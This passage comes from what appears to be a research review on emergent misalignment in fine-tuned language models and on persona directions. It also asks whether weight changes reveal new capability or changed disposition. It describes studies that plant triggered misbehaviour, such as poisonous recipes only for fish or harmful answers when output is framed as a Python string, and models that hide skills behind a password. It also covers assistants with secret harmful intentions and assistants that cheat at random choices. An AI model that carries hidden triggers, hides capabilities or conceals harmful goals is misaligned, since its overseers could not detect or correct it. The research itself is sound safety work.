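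The evidence for reweighting is better than the evidence for a new circuit, since the study did not identify the components of any such circuit. Full fine-tuning never passed through a misaligned phase, with at most 0.75 percent of answers misaligned at any checkpoint while insecure code became more common. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona direction by nearly the same amount on secure code as on insecure code. This shift therefore seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on these models, and it doesn't show that the network learned a special solution for insecure code.

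The contrast between the methods is also limited to certain models and data. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA caused little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of its answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligns GPT-4o.

To explain these exceptions, Drake and Eberstadt propose that the result depends on capacity and on how far the task is from broad misalignment in the model's representations. On this account, medical advice is close enough that even full fine-tuning leads to broad misalignment, and in GPT-4o code is close too. They admit that their measure of distance is weak and that they cannot apply it to GPT-4o, so for now this explanation could fit almost any exception.

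### Amplifying a persona or eroding alignment

Fine-tuning might cause misalignment without strengthening any character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes a model's alignment, so the model drifts back toward how it behaved before safety training. Amplification and erosion can produce the same answers, but they would change the inside of the network in different ways.

Drake and Eberstadt tested this with a second direction, the assistant's average activations minus those of its base model. Moving backward along this direction would be erosion, and moving forward along the persona direction would be amplification. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so a model could move along either one without moving much along the other.

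All the fine-tuned assistants moved back toward the base model by a similar amount (cosines between −0.75 and −0.80), whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only LoRA on insecure code moved the model toward the persona, and only those models showed much misalignment. The fully fine-tuned models moved just as far back toward the base model but gave almost no misaligned answers, so that movement, by this measure, is not enough to produce misalignment.

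This comparison is somewhat circular, because the persona direction was computed from answers by LoRA-trained models, but further training runs gave the same result. There is also behavioral evidence from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse requests. Although this version had much less safety training to lose, training on harmful advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version.

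Erosion may still contribute in other cases, such as the upvoted chemistry answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the misaligned model tended to score worst on the same questions as a pretrained model, with correlations of around 0.3. A partial return to the pretrained model would produce this pattern, but so would characters learned in pretraining.

### Moving the direction and pushing against it

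Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction causes misalignment by extracting it from one model and adding it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83 percent of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. They had to use another model because steering the base model mostly made its answers incoherent. The effect is real but small, and the average leaves out a fourth training run that produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

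The model trained on bad medical advice allowed a better test of removal. Ablating its own persona direction at the most effective layers lowered misalignment from 21 to 10 percent, while ablating random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore accounts for about half of this model's misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions or on something that isn't a single direction.

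Steering away from the persona direction throughout training had the opposite effect. In a 7B model learning from bad medical advice, it raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 percent. Steering with random directions resulted in 15 to 20 percent.

This makes sense if the network learns to compensate. Suppose fitting the medical data requires the activations to move a distance $s$ along the persona direction, and the researchers subtract $\alpha$ during training. The weights then have to supply an amount $\delta$ such that

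$$\delta - \alpha = s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = s + \alpha$$

When the steering stops, the model is further along the direction than if it had been trained without steering. Adding the direction during training should leave it less far along, because the weights then need to supply only $s - \alpha$. Chen and colleagues use this method to prevent models from acquiring unwanted traits. The result is good evidence that the network relies on the persona direction to fit the medical data.

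Another method worked better for Drake and Eberstadt, who removed the persona direction completely from some layers during LoRA training on insecure code, then restored it for testing. This lowered misalignment in coherent prose answers from 5.1 to 2.0 percent. They attribute the different outcomes to the data, since harmful medical advice is openly harmful and insecure code is not. But the two experiments also differed in model size, training method and intervention. Removing a direction sets it to zero whatever the weights are, so adjusting them to compensate doesn't help in training. The difference in intervention alone might explain why only one of them backfired.

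### Whether there is one misaligned persona

If every kind of harmful training amplified the same harmful character, it would produce similar directions in every misaligned model. Soligo and colleagues reported this in 2025 for models trained on several kinds of bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Later comparisons that include models trained on code do not support it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions that came from training Olmo 3.1 32B on different data. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 percent.

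After correcting for directions in which all activations tend to vary together, Drake and Eberstadt found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 between directions from four kinds of harmful data. Directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs don't explain the low values.

These results rule out a single universal evil persona, but fine-tuning could still be selecting among several, such as a reckless doctor and a malicious programmer. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of toxic and sarcastic features. However, this version of the selection view yields fewer predictions unless researchers specify the characters beforehand.

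### Damage to the whole cast of characters

The selection account assumes that fine-tuning leaves the characters intact. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful training also damages the network's ability to represent different characters and keep them consistent, which they call persona-model collapse.

Researchers had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. Before fine-tuning, 19 percent of GPT-4o's ratings were at one end of the scale. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code, so the characters' opinions had become much cruder.

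However, it also rose to 48 percent after training on secure code. Benign training therefore produced 29 points of the 54-point increase, or a little over half. The share was different for other measures:

| Measure | After insecure code | After secure code | Share also caused by secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, extreme answers about morality | up 54 points | up 29 points | 54% |
| GPT-4o, extreme answers about personality | up 31 points | down 3 points | none |
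| Four models, consistency of repeated answers about morality | down 75% | down 60% | 80% |
| Qwen3, number of dimensions separating characters, last layer | down 10.5% | down about 3.5% | 33% |

The 80 percent share depends on defining consistency as one divided by the typical spread of repeated answers. The 75 percent fall for insecure code means the spread grew to about four times its original size, and the 60 percent fall for secure code means it grew to two and a half times. Secure code therefore increased the spread about half as much as insecure code did. By either measure, much of the apparent collapse is an ordinary effect of this kind of fine-tuning.

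After secure training, answers that varied usually moved by one point on the scale, while after insecure training they more often moved by two or more. General loss of ability is an unlikely cause of this instability, since insecure training caused no detectable drop on a broad test of knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered every question correctly in a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

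Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with original models told to play toxic characters. The toxic characters gave low ratings to caring and fairness. Most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything. None of the toxic characters they tried matched this pattern, which suggests that the misaligned models had done more than adopt one of them.

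The internal evidence is weaker. Activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer dimensions in the misaligned Qwen3, and moving all the characters in a darker direction could not alone have caused this. But the reduction was on average only half a percentage point larger than after secure training across the network's 94 layers, and the difference was clear only near the last layers. Qwen3 is also a poor model for this test, because even secure training lowered its coherence score from 99 to 46.

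Together, these results favor selection plus some damage over selection alone, but the damage may not cause the misalignment. Costa and Vicente suggest a test in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it originally did. If the model still became misaligned, a change in which character it plays would be enough to cause the misalignment. If it didn't, the damage would probably be part of the cause.

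### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Li and colleagues propose that the model generalizes from its training data to similar prompts, an explanation that doesn't involve personas. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets.

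They then made models behave badly by telling them to be evil or showing them eight evil answers. If emergent misalignment were a general switch to an evil persona, these models should have shown a similar pattern. The average correlations were instead −0.08 for the instruction and +0.43 for the examples. But results varied greatly between models. The instruction gave −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

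The high correlation for fine-tuning is also less impressive than it seems. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and used each group's average score, which hides most of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the correlation for the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers showed the same trend.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its subject. With the same content, data written as code caused about half as much misalignment, on average, as data written as advice. A character who gives dangerous advice should be recognizable in either format, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference well.

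These results count against the idea that the model becomes the same villain on every prompt. Selection among characters could still be right, but it predicts spillover only if the Assistant is much the same character from one prompt to the next, and the results cast doubt on that assumption. Without it, selection can explain what misaligned answers look like but not which prompts will produce them. Li and colleagues' distance measure predicts which prompts will, but it doesn't explain why the answers resemble those of comic villains.

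### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow

A model that learned to write insecure code but otherwise behaved well would also fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues ask why training doesn't usually produce such a model. According to Drake and Eberstadt, and to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found that the broadly misaligned solution reaches a lower loss and is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

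A simplified model shows why the narrow solution might cost more. Suppose adding a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ makes answers harmful. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could teach the network either of these:

$$h' = h + v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + m(x)\, v$$

Here $m(x)$ is 1 when the prompt $x$ is about medicine and 0 otherwise. Both versions give the same results on the training data because every prompt there is about medicine. The second version also has to detect the topic and use it to control $v$, which doesn't improve its fit to that data. Reweighting an existing trait everywhere is therefore easier than building a switch that limits it to one topic.

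Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. No schedule made the model much better behaved in general while fitting the data equally well. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, higher LoRA ranks reduced broad misalignment and produced somewhat more insecure code, as we would expect if the narrow solution needs more capacity.

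The simplified model also predicts that the switch will appear once training rewards it, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it does. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 percent that contained fish were poisonous, and the rest were safe. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, and many of the questions it answered this way were unrelated to recipes.

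They saw the same thing when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, as in the coding data. The harmful behavior in these models may well come from pretraining, but fine-tuning must have taught them when to use it.

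## Whether a base model predicts how its assistant will behave

If post-training only selects a character that the base model can already write, then a base model given a description of that character should predict much of what the assistant does, including things its developers never trained it to do. Base models do predict a good deal about their assistants, but post-trained models also have some habits that their base models lack.

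### Reading a hidden intention

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told the assistant Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious, and the rest read like ordinary advice.

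The base model then scored each answer $x$ under two headers, $h_A$ and $h_B$. Each header described a different kind of assistant and ended with the user's question. The score is

$$\Lambda = \log P(x \mid h_A) - \log P(x \mid h_B)$$

A positive score means the answer is more likely to come from assistant A. Amram calls this persona-header likelihood evaluation, and adds up the scores when there are several answers.

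One comparison was between the secretly harmful assistant and one that secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend. Two of the harmful assistant's answers, about a lazy group member and about confidential information, scored 0.7 and 1.1. These sum to 1.8, and $e^{1.8}$ is about 6, so the base model gave the pair about six times the probability under the harmful header as under the friendly one. The friendly assistant's answers to the same questions scored −1.4 and −0.5, so the pair was nearly seven times as probable under the friendly header.

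These odds are overstated. When Amram checked the scores against the true sources, he found that a score in this comparison should count for only about 0.3 times its stated value. That reduces odds of 6 to 1 to roughly 1.7 to 1, so an auditor would need many answers.

Amram measures success by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen sample from the harmful assistant scores higher than one from the ordinary assistant. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC for distinguishing the secretly harmful assistant from one with no hidden prompt was 0.62 with single answers and 0.94 with 30.

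Independent pieces of weak evidence should add up in about this way. The average difference between the two assistants' totals grows in proportion to the number of answers $k$, but the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then

$$\text{AUC}_k \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.62, this predicts 0.95 for 30 answers.

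Amram also showed the two system prompts to other models and asked which assistant had written each answer. With 30 answers, GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.48 and the model that had written the answers reached 0.36, where guessing would give 0.5. The base model's probabilities therefore contain information that is missing from the assistant's own guesses.

The method failed when the two assistants with secret intentions wrote number sequences instead of advice (AUC 0.52), though it worked on number sequences from models told to love owls or trains (0.96). There is also some doubt about what the 0.94 measures, because a vaguer header that mentioned a hidden intention but not harm separated the harmful assistant from the ordinary one just as well. That header also flagged the owl-loving assistant, which had no hidden intention, so it was mostly detecting that the model had been given some special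 instruction. The comparison between secret harm and secret friendship avoids this problem, and the base model still reached 0.88 on it.

All these traits came from system prompts, which don't change a model's weights, so the experiment shows only that a base model and its assistant respond to descriptions of a character in partly similar ways. It didn't test whether a base model can recognize a disposition that fine-tuning has built into the weights. If fine-tuning had formed a new circuit for a hidden goal, there might be no header that made the resulting answers more likely under the base model.

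Amram fine-tuned copies of the assistant on the secretly harmful answers, and the base model could still identify these copies without a system prompt (0.94). But the copies were no more harmful than controls. They had probably just learned to imitate text that already contained the signal. A better test would be to train a model to pursue a hidden goal, confirm that it does so when it gets the chance, and then score its harmless answers.

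### Tendencies that depend on the base model

Another approach is to fine-tune different base models on the same data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

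However, testing the base models might not have predicted these biases. One of the tests measures how prior beliefs affect a model's judgment of valid arguments, on a scale from −1 to 1. The base models scored almost the same, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, but after their original fine-tuning OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves latent biases that fine-tuning brings out. If so, a base model can strongly influence its assistant's behavior without showing that behavior itself.

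Predicting from the base model's own behavior works better for prompted characters. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in a described person, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the answers of seven pairs of base and post-trained models. Multiplying all of a base model's shifts by a single number predicted the post-trained model's shifts on new questions fairly well, accounting for 64 to 79 percent of their squared size.

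This is close to what reweighting predicts, but in three models with separate checkpoints for each stage, a single multiplier described the change during DPO much better than the change during supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-3, for example, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effects of most attributes but weakened those of gender.

### Adding AI characters to the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether changing how pretraining text describes AI changes how the Assistant behaves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's data and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, to the data for two others. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

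The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. This table shows how often the models chose the misaligned one:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

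All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant's behavior in ways that later training doesn't erase.

The documents about badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. In the main experiment, they made the base model more misaligned, but after post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as evidence that such descriptions make the assistant worse. The documents did have a lasting bad effect in some versions where the researchers added them late in training. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more examples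 of bad behavior early on may make it easier for post-training to target.

The post-training was also a weak test of whether the good characters would persist. Its safety data mostly covered harmful requests from users, while the scenarios tested for deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The study used no reinforcement learning and trained only one model of each kind.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives more evidence that early pretraining text matters. Among 3-billion-parameter models given the same post-training, those trained on the first-person reflections throughout pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while those trained on them only near the end did not. The benefit shrank when the post-training replies didn't match the character in the reflections. This fits the view that post-training selects a persona learned in pretraining, because a good character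 can't help if post-training selects a different one. But the same special token introduced both the reflections and, later, the assistant's replies, so some of the effect may have come from this shared label rather than from any resemblance between the characters.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories whose characters have different habits. The assistant picked up habits mainly from the characters most like it, which suggests that resemblance matters. Base models prompted to play an assistant showed the same pattern, so the effect doesn't require a character formed in post-training.

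A small amount of fine-tuning can override a character learned this way. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships. Some dispatchers follow a charter of rules even when it costs more. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice of crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. If 164 of the examples had favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

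This is discouraging for developers, but it is what selection would predict. Suppose a charter-follower breaks the rules for profit 5 percent of the time and a profit-seeker does so 95 percent of the time. Each conflicting example then favors the profit-seeker by 19 to 1, and three of them favor it by nearly 7,000 to 1. The other 8,028 examples are equally likely under both motives, so they provide no evidence against the profit-seeker. Selection less easily explains why the profit-seeking model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A single consistent character would normally have changed its opinions along with its choices, although a hypocritical one might not.

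### Predicting what people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, then measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version.

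The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the post-trained models became worse.

We would expect some loss if post-training selects a careful, knowledgeable character, since such a character makes fewer human mistakes. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where people often rely on shortcuts. However, the models had to predict what a participant would do, not answer as an assistant, and those predictions should have stayed the same if post-training had changed only the Assistant. Binz and colleagues also found that post-trained models' greater certainty in their answers did not fully explain the loss.

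Fine-tuning does not always make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from human experiments, became better at predicting people, even in experiments that were not in its training data. The effect of post-training on these predictions seems to depend on what developers train the model to do.

### Habits outside the Assistant's turn

The earlier coin-flip experiment shows a more specific change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the Assistant's preferred outcomes even in the user's turn, while its base model did not. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Nguyen used 100 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks, and varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin stood for each, so that a general bias toward heads would cancel out.

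Nguyen measured bias as the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one. This bias was close to zero in most base models and generally grew with size in the post-trained ones. In the largest pair, the post-trained model's bias was about as strong as Claude's. The bias also appeared in text without chat formatting. Within each model, it tended to be larger for the harmful tasks that the assistant rejected most strongly when asked to choose.

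In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias appeared during DPO, rising to 0.40, which means a 70 percent chance of the harmless outcome. A related reasoning model also went through DPO but developed almost no bias. Its preference data compared stronger and weaker reasoning rather than better and worse behavior by an assistant. Training on the Assistant's conduct therefore seems to have caused the bias.

The OLMo base model was more biased internally than its output showed. Nguyen applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see what it would have predicted if processing had stopped there. The bias reached 0.31 late in the network before the last layers reduced it to 0.10, so testing only the base model's output would have missed most of it. Supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the bias in the earlier layers, and DPO then brought it back at about twice its original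 strength. Post-training therefore did not produce the final bias simply by weakening the last layers' correction.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found another behavior that spreads in a similar way. They gave each model its own answers and answers from other models, and measured how uncertain its next-token predictions were. Large post-trained models' predictions were more certain on their own answers, but base models' were not. In OLMo 3 32B, supervised fine-tuning produced this difference only in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text.

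Post-training may have produced this by strengthening an existing effect rather than building a new mechanism. A base model also becomes more certain after a run of predictable tokens, and a model's own text is mostly predictable to it.

### Leaked traits or the model's own preferences

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for the coin flips:

- **Persona leakage:** post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, which fits the operating system view.
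- **The model's own preferences:** the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, as the shoggoth view would suggest.
- **A favorable story:** the network has learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like, although no character is arranging this.

A simpler explanation is that post-training taught the model what users usually request. Nguyen argues against this because safety training contains many harmful requests, which should make the model expect more of them. That argument is not very strong, since most requests in chat data are harmless. Models fine-tuned to give harmful advice provide better evidence against this explanation, because their bias toward harmless outcomes changed even though the users in the training data asked ordinary, harmless questions. After training on risky financial advice, the bias fell from 0.62 to 0.11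 in Qwen 2.5 14B. The same kind of training reversed the bias in Llama 3.1 8B.

This result fits leakage, but harmful training could also have changed preferences held by the network itself. Nguyen suggests fine-tuning models to have clearly different characters and checking whether the bias follows each one. Changing the character with only a system prompt might also help. If a prompt that made the Assistant prefer harmful tasks also reversed the bias in the coin flips, leakage would be the more likely explanation, because the weights would be the same. If the coin flips still favored harmless tasks, the preference would have to come from something other than the character the model was playing.

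Letting the model flip the coin in its own turn would be less informative. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that assistants asked to choose an activity at random tend to choose ones they prefer. When they could use the current time as a source of randomness, they often decided how to interpret the number only after seeing it. A character with preferences could cheat this way, so explaining the result doesn't require any preferences outside the Assistant. Bias in the user's turn is harder to attribute to the character alone, because the Assistant isn't speaking there.

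## Whether a change of disposition can be told apart from a gain in capability

An inspector who compares a model before and after fine-tuning would like to know whether it can now do something it could not do before, or is only more inclined to do something it already could. There is an argument that the inside of the network should show which:

1. Models gain capabilities by forming new circuits, mostly in pretraining.
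2. Models change their dispositions by reweighting existing circuits, mostly in fine-tuning.
3. New structure and reweighted structure look different inside a network.

If all three are true, new structure is a sign of a gain in capability, and reweighted structure is a sign of a change in disposition.

### Problems with the premises

The first premise is mainly about pretraining, but the inspector wants to classify what happened during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often raises test scores while adding very little to the model. In one case, training thirteen parameters raised a model's arithmetic score by 15 points. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it lacked, as it probably did for the small models that learned chess.

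The second premise has exceptions too. Reweighting explains much about refusal and character traits, but the GPT-4o model that learned to give poisonous recipes only when the dish contained fish also had to learn which prompts to answer harmfully. Pretraining shapes dispositions as well as capabilities. Tice and colleagues made an assistant behave better by adding documents about well-behaved AI to its pretraining data.

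The argument can fail even if both premises are usually right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reweighting explains 95 percent of disposition changes in fine-tuning and 80 percent of capability gains, and that the two kinds of change are equally common. An inspector who finds only reweighting should estimate the chance of a disposition change as $0.95/(0.95+0.80)$, or 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Finding new structure would be more useful, since it would make a capability gain 80 percent likely.

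### Two distinctions

The argument runs together two questions: whether the change is in what the model can do or in what it tends to do, and whether the model already had what the change needed. Each combination has at least one plausible example:

| | Already present before fine-tuning | New |
|---|---|---|
| **Disposition** | Qwen 1.5 refuses more often, using a direction its base model already used | GPT-4o gives harmful answers when a prompt mentions fishing |
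| **Capability** | A model shows a skill it had been trained to hide | A small model learns chess |

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the capabilities out without it. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt or writing the first words of the model's reply worked moderately well, and steering was not effective.

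Fine-tuning such a model changes when it uses a skill it already had. If capability means what a model can do with some prompt or light adaptation, this is a change of disposition, even though benchmarks run before and after fine-tuning would show a large gain in capability. Strictly applied, this definition moves the hidden skill into the top row and means that every true capability gain is new.

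Part of the first premise would then hold, but the top right cell would still be a problem. The link between fish and harmful answers was new, so an internal sign that reliably detects new structure would flag this model as well as the chess player. To tell disposition from capability, a sign has to differ between the rows of the table, not only between the columns.

The steering result also shows that steering can produce false negatives. Earlier experiments treated successful steering as evidence that a model already had what it needed for a behavior. Here the researchers knew the skill was present, but steering failed to bring it out.

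### How many weights change

The simplest measure is how many of the weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO, changed only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent.

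They also computed the rank of each change, which is the number of independent directions it involves. Here are four of the models, two with preference training and two with reinforcement learning for reasoning:

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged | Rank, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Preference (DPO) | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Preference (KTO) | 81.2% | 99.2% |
| Eurus 2 7B | Reasoning (PRIME) | 77.0% | 99.5% |
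| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reasoning (GRPO) | 68.5% | 99.4% |

Preference training mainly changes which replies a model favors, while reasoning training raises its scores on hard problems. The two produce weight changes of nearly the same rank and leave similar shares of the weights unchanged. This comparison gives no evidence that rank or sparsity can distinguish a change of disposition from a gain in capability, but it is a weak test, because reasoning training may itself mostly bring out what the base model could already do.

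The much larger gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning looks more promising, especially since distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, seems to teach new ways of reasoning. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also changed few weights when it used the model's own filtered answers. They attribute this mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Where the data comes from is at least related to whether the model learns something new, though a model that has learned only a new style can also write text very unlike what it wrote before.

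### Changes too small to record

Later studies found that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that at each step of reinforcement learning, about 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent did not change in bfloat16 value.

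A change to a weight $w$ disappears in rounding unless it is larger than about $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so a visible change would take about thirteen steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these steps can add up, but many never reach the threshold. Supervised fine-tuning generally uses larger learning rates, which make more of the changes large enough to remain after rounding.

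In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning in a 32-bit format. The models performed just as well, but their weight updates were no longer sparse. An inspector who relied on sparsity would therefore reach different conclusions about two equally good models because of a setting unrelated to what they learned.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference below 0.00001, so a weight of 0.001 could change by almost 1 percent and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a threshold that scales with the size of the weight. In their collection of models, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights by this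 measure, but its range is very wide.

Some of that range probably reflects the amount of training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues. Five models in the collection Zhu and colleagues studied started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The three trained on only mathematics or only code kept 45 to 54 percent of their weights unchanged, while the two trained on a broad mixture kept 36 and 38 percent. The broad mixture was also used for an unusually long run of over 3,000 steps, so this difference doesn't establish that broader training builds more.

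### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places from run to run. They compared the five models in pairs, using one attention matrix from the thirteenth layer. Of the weights that changed in at least one model of a pair, 58 percent on average changed in both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. The models had learned from different data with different algorithms, so the pattern seems to come largely from the pretrained network.

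The location of the changes is therefore a poor sign of what the model learned. If training on mathematics and training on code produce similar patterns of change because both start from the same network, training on honesty might produce a similar pattern too.

The changed weights are much too widely spread to identify a particular circuit that training built. They make up up to 30 percent of a model's weights and are distributed fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices, in every layer. Mukherjee and colleagues froze all the other weights and trained again from the start, and the resulting model was almost identical to the original fine-tuned one. This shows that training can work without changing the other weights, but it gives little evidence about what the changed ones do.

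The number of weights that training has to change is probably more informative than the number it does change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a few random parameters or a few kilobytes can have a large effect, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. This doesn't show whether the change was in disposition or capability, however, because a few bits could unlock either a hidden skill or a hidden tendency to deceive.

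### New axes in the weight matrices

Intruder dimensions, the prominent new axes that LoRA adds to weight matrices, look at first like direct evidence of something new. Shuttleworth and colleagues count an axis as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original axis is below a threshold.

An axis can be nearly unrelated to each original axis without being new in a strong sense. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 4,096 original axes at right angles to one another, and together they span the whole space. A vector that mixes them all equally is made entirely of original axes, but it would count as an intruder because its cosine with each one is only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016.

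The training method also has a larger effect than the task. In Llama 2 7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders after LoRA training at ranks up to at least 256, on both mathematics and code, but almost none after full fine-tuning. At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none. The learning rate and the scaling of the LoRA update also affected the number of intruders. More training data produced more intruders until the number leveled off.

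Anyone who took intruders as a sign of new capability would therefore conclude that LoRA had taught a model mathematics and that full fine-tuning on mathematics had not. Activations present a similar problem, since Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code moved a model opposite ways along a persona direction. Intruders might still be useful for comparing models trained at the same rank with the same settings, but researchers would have to vary whether the base model already knew the task, which this study did not do.

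Zhu and colleagues compared training stages and found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the main axes of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them more. The two stages usually train on different text, which may explain the difference, so the result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning reweights existing personas while supervised fine-tuning builds new circuits.

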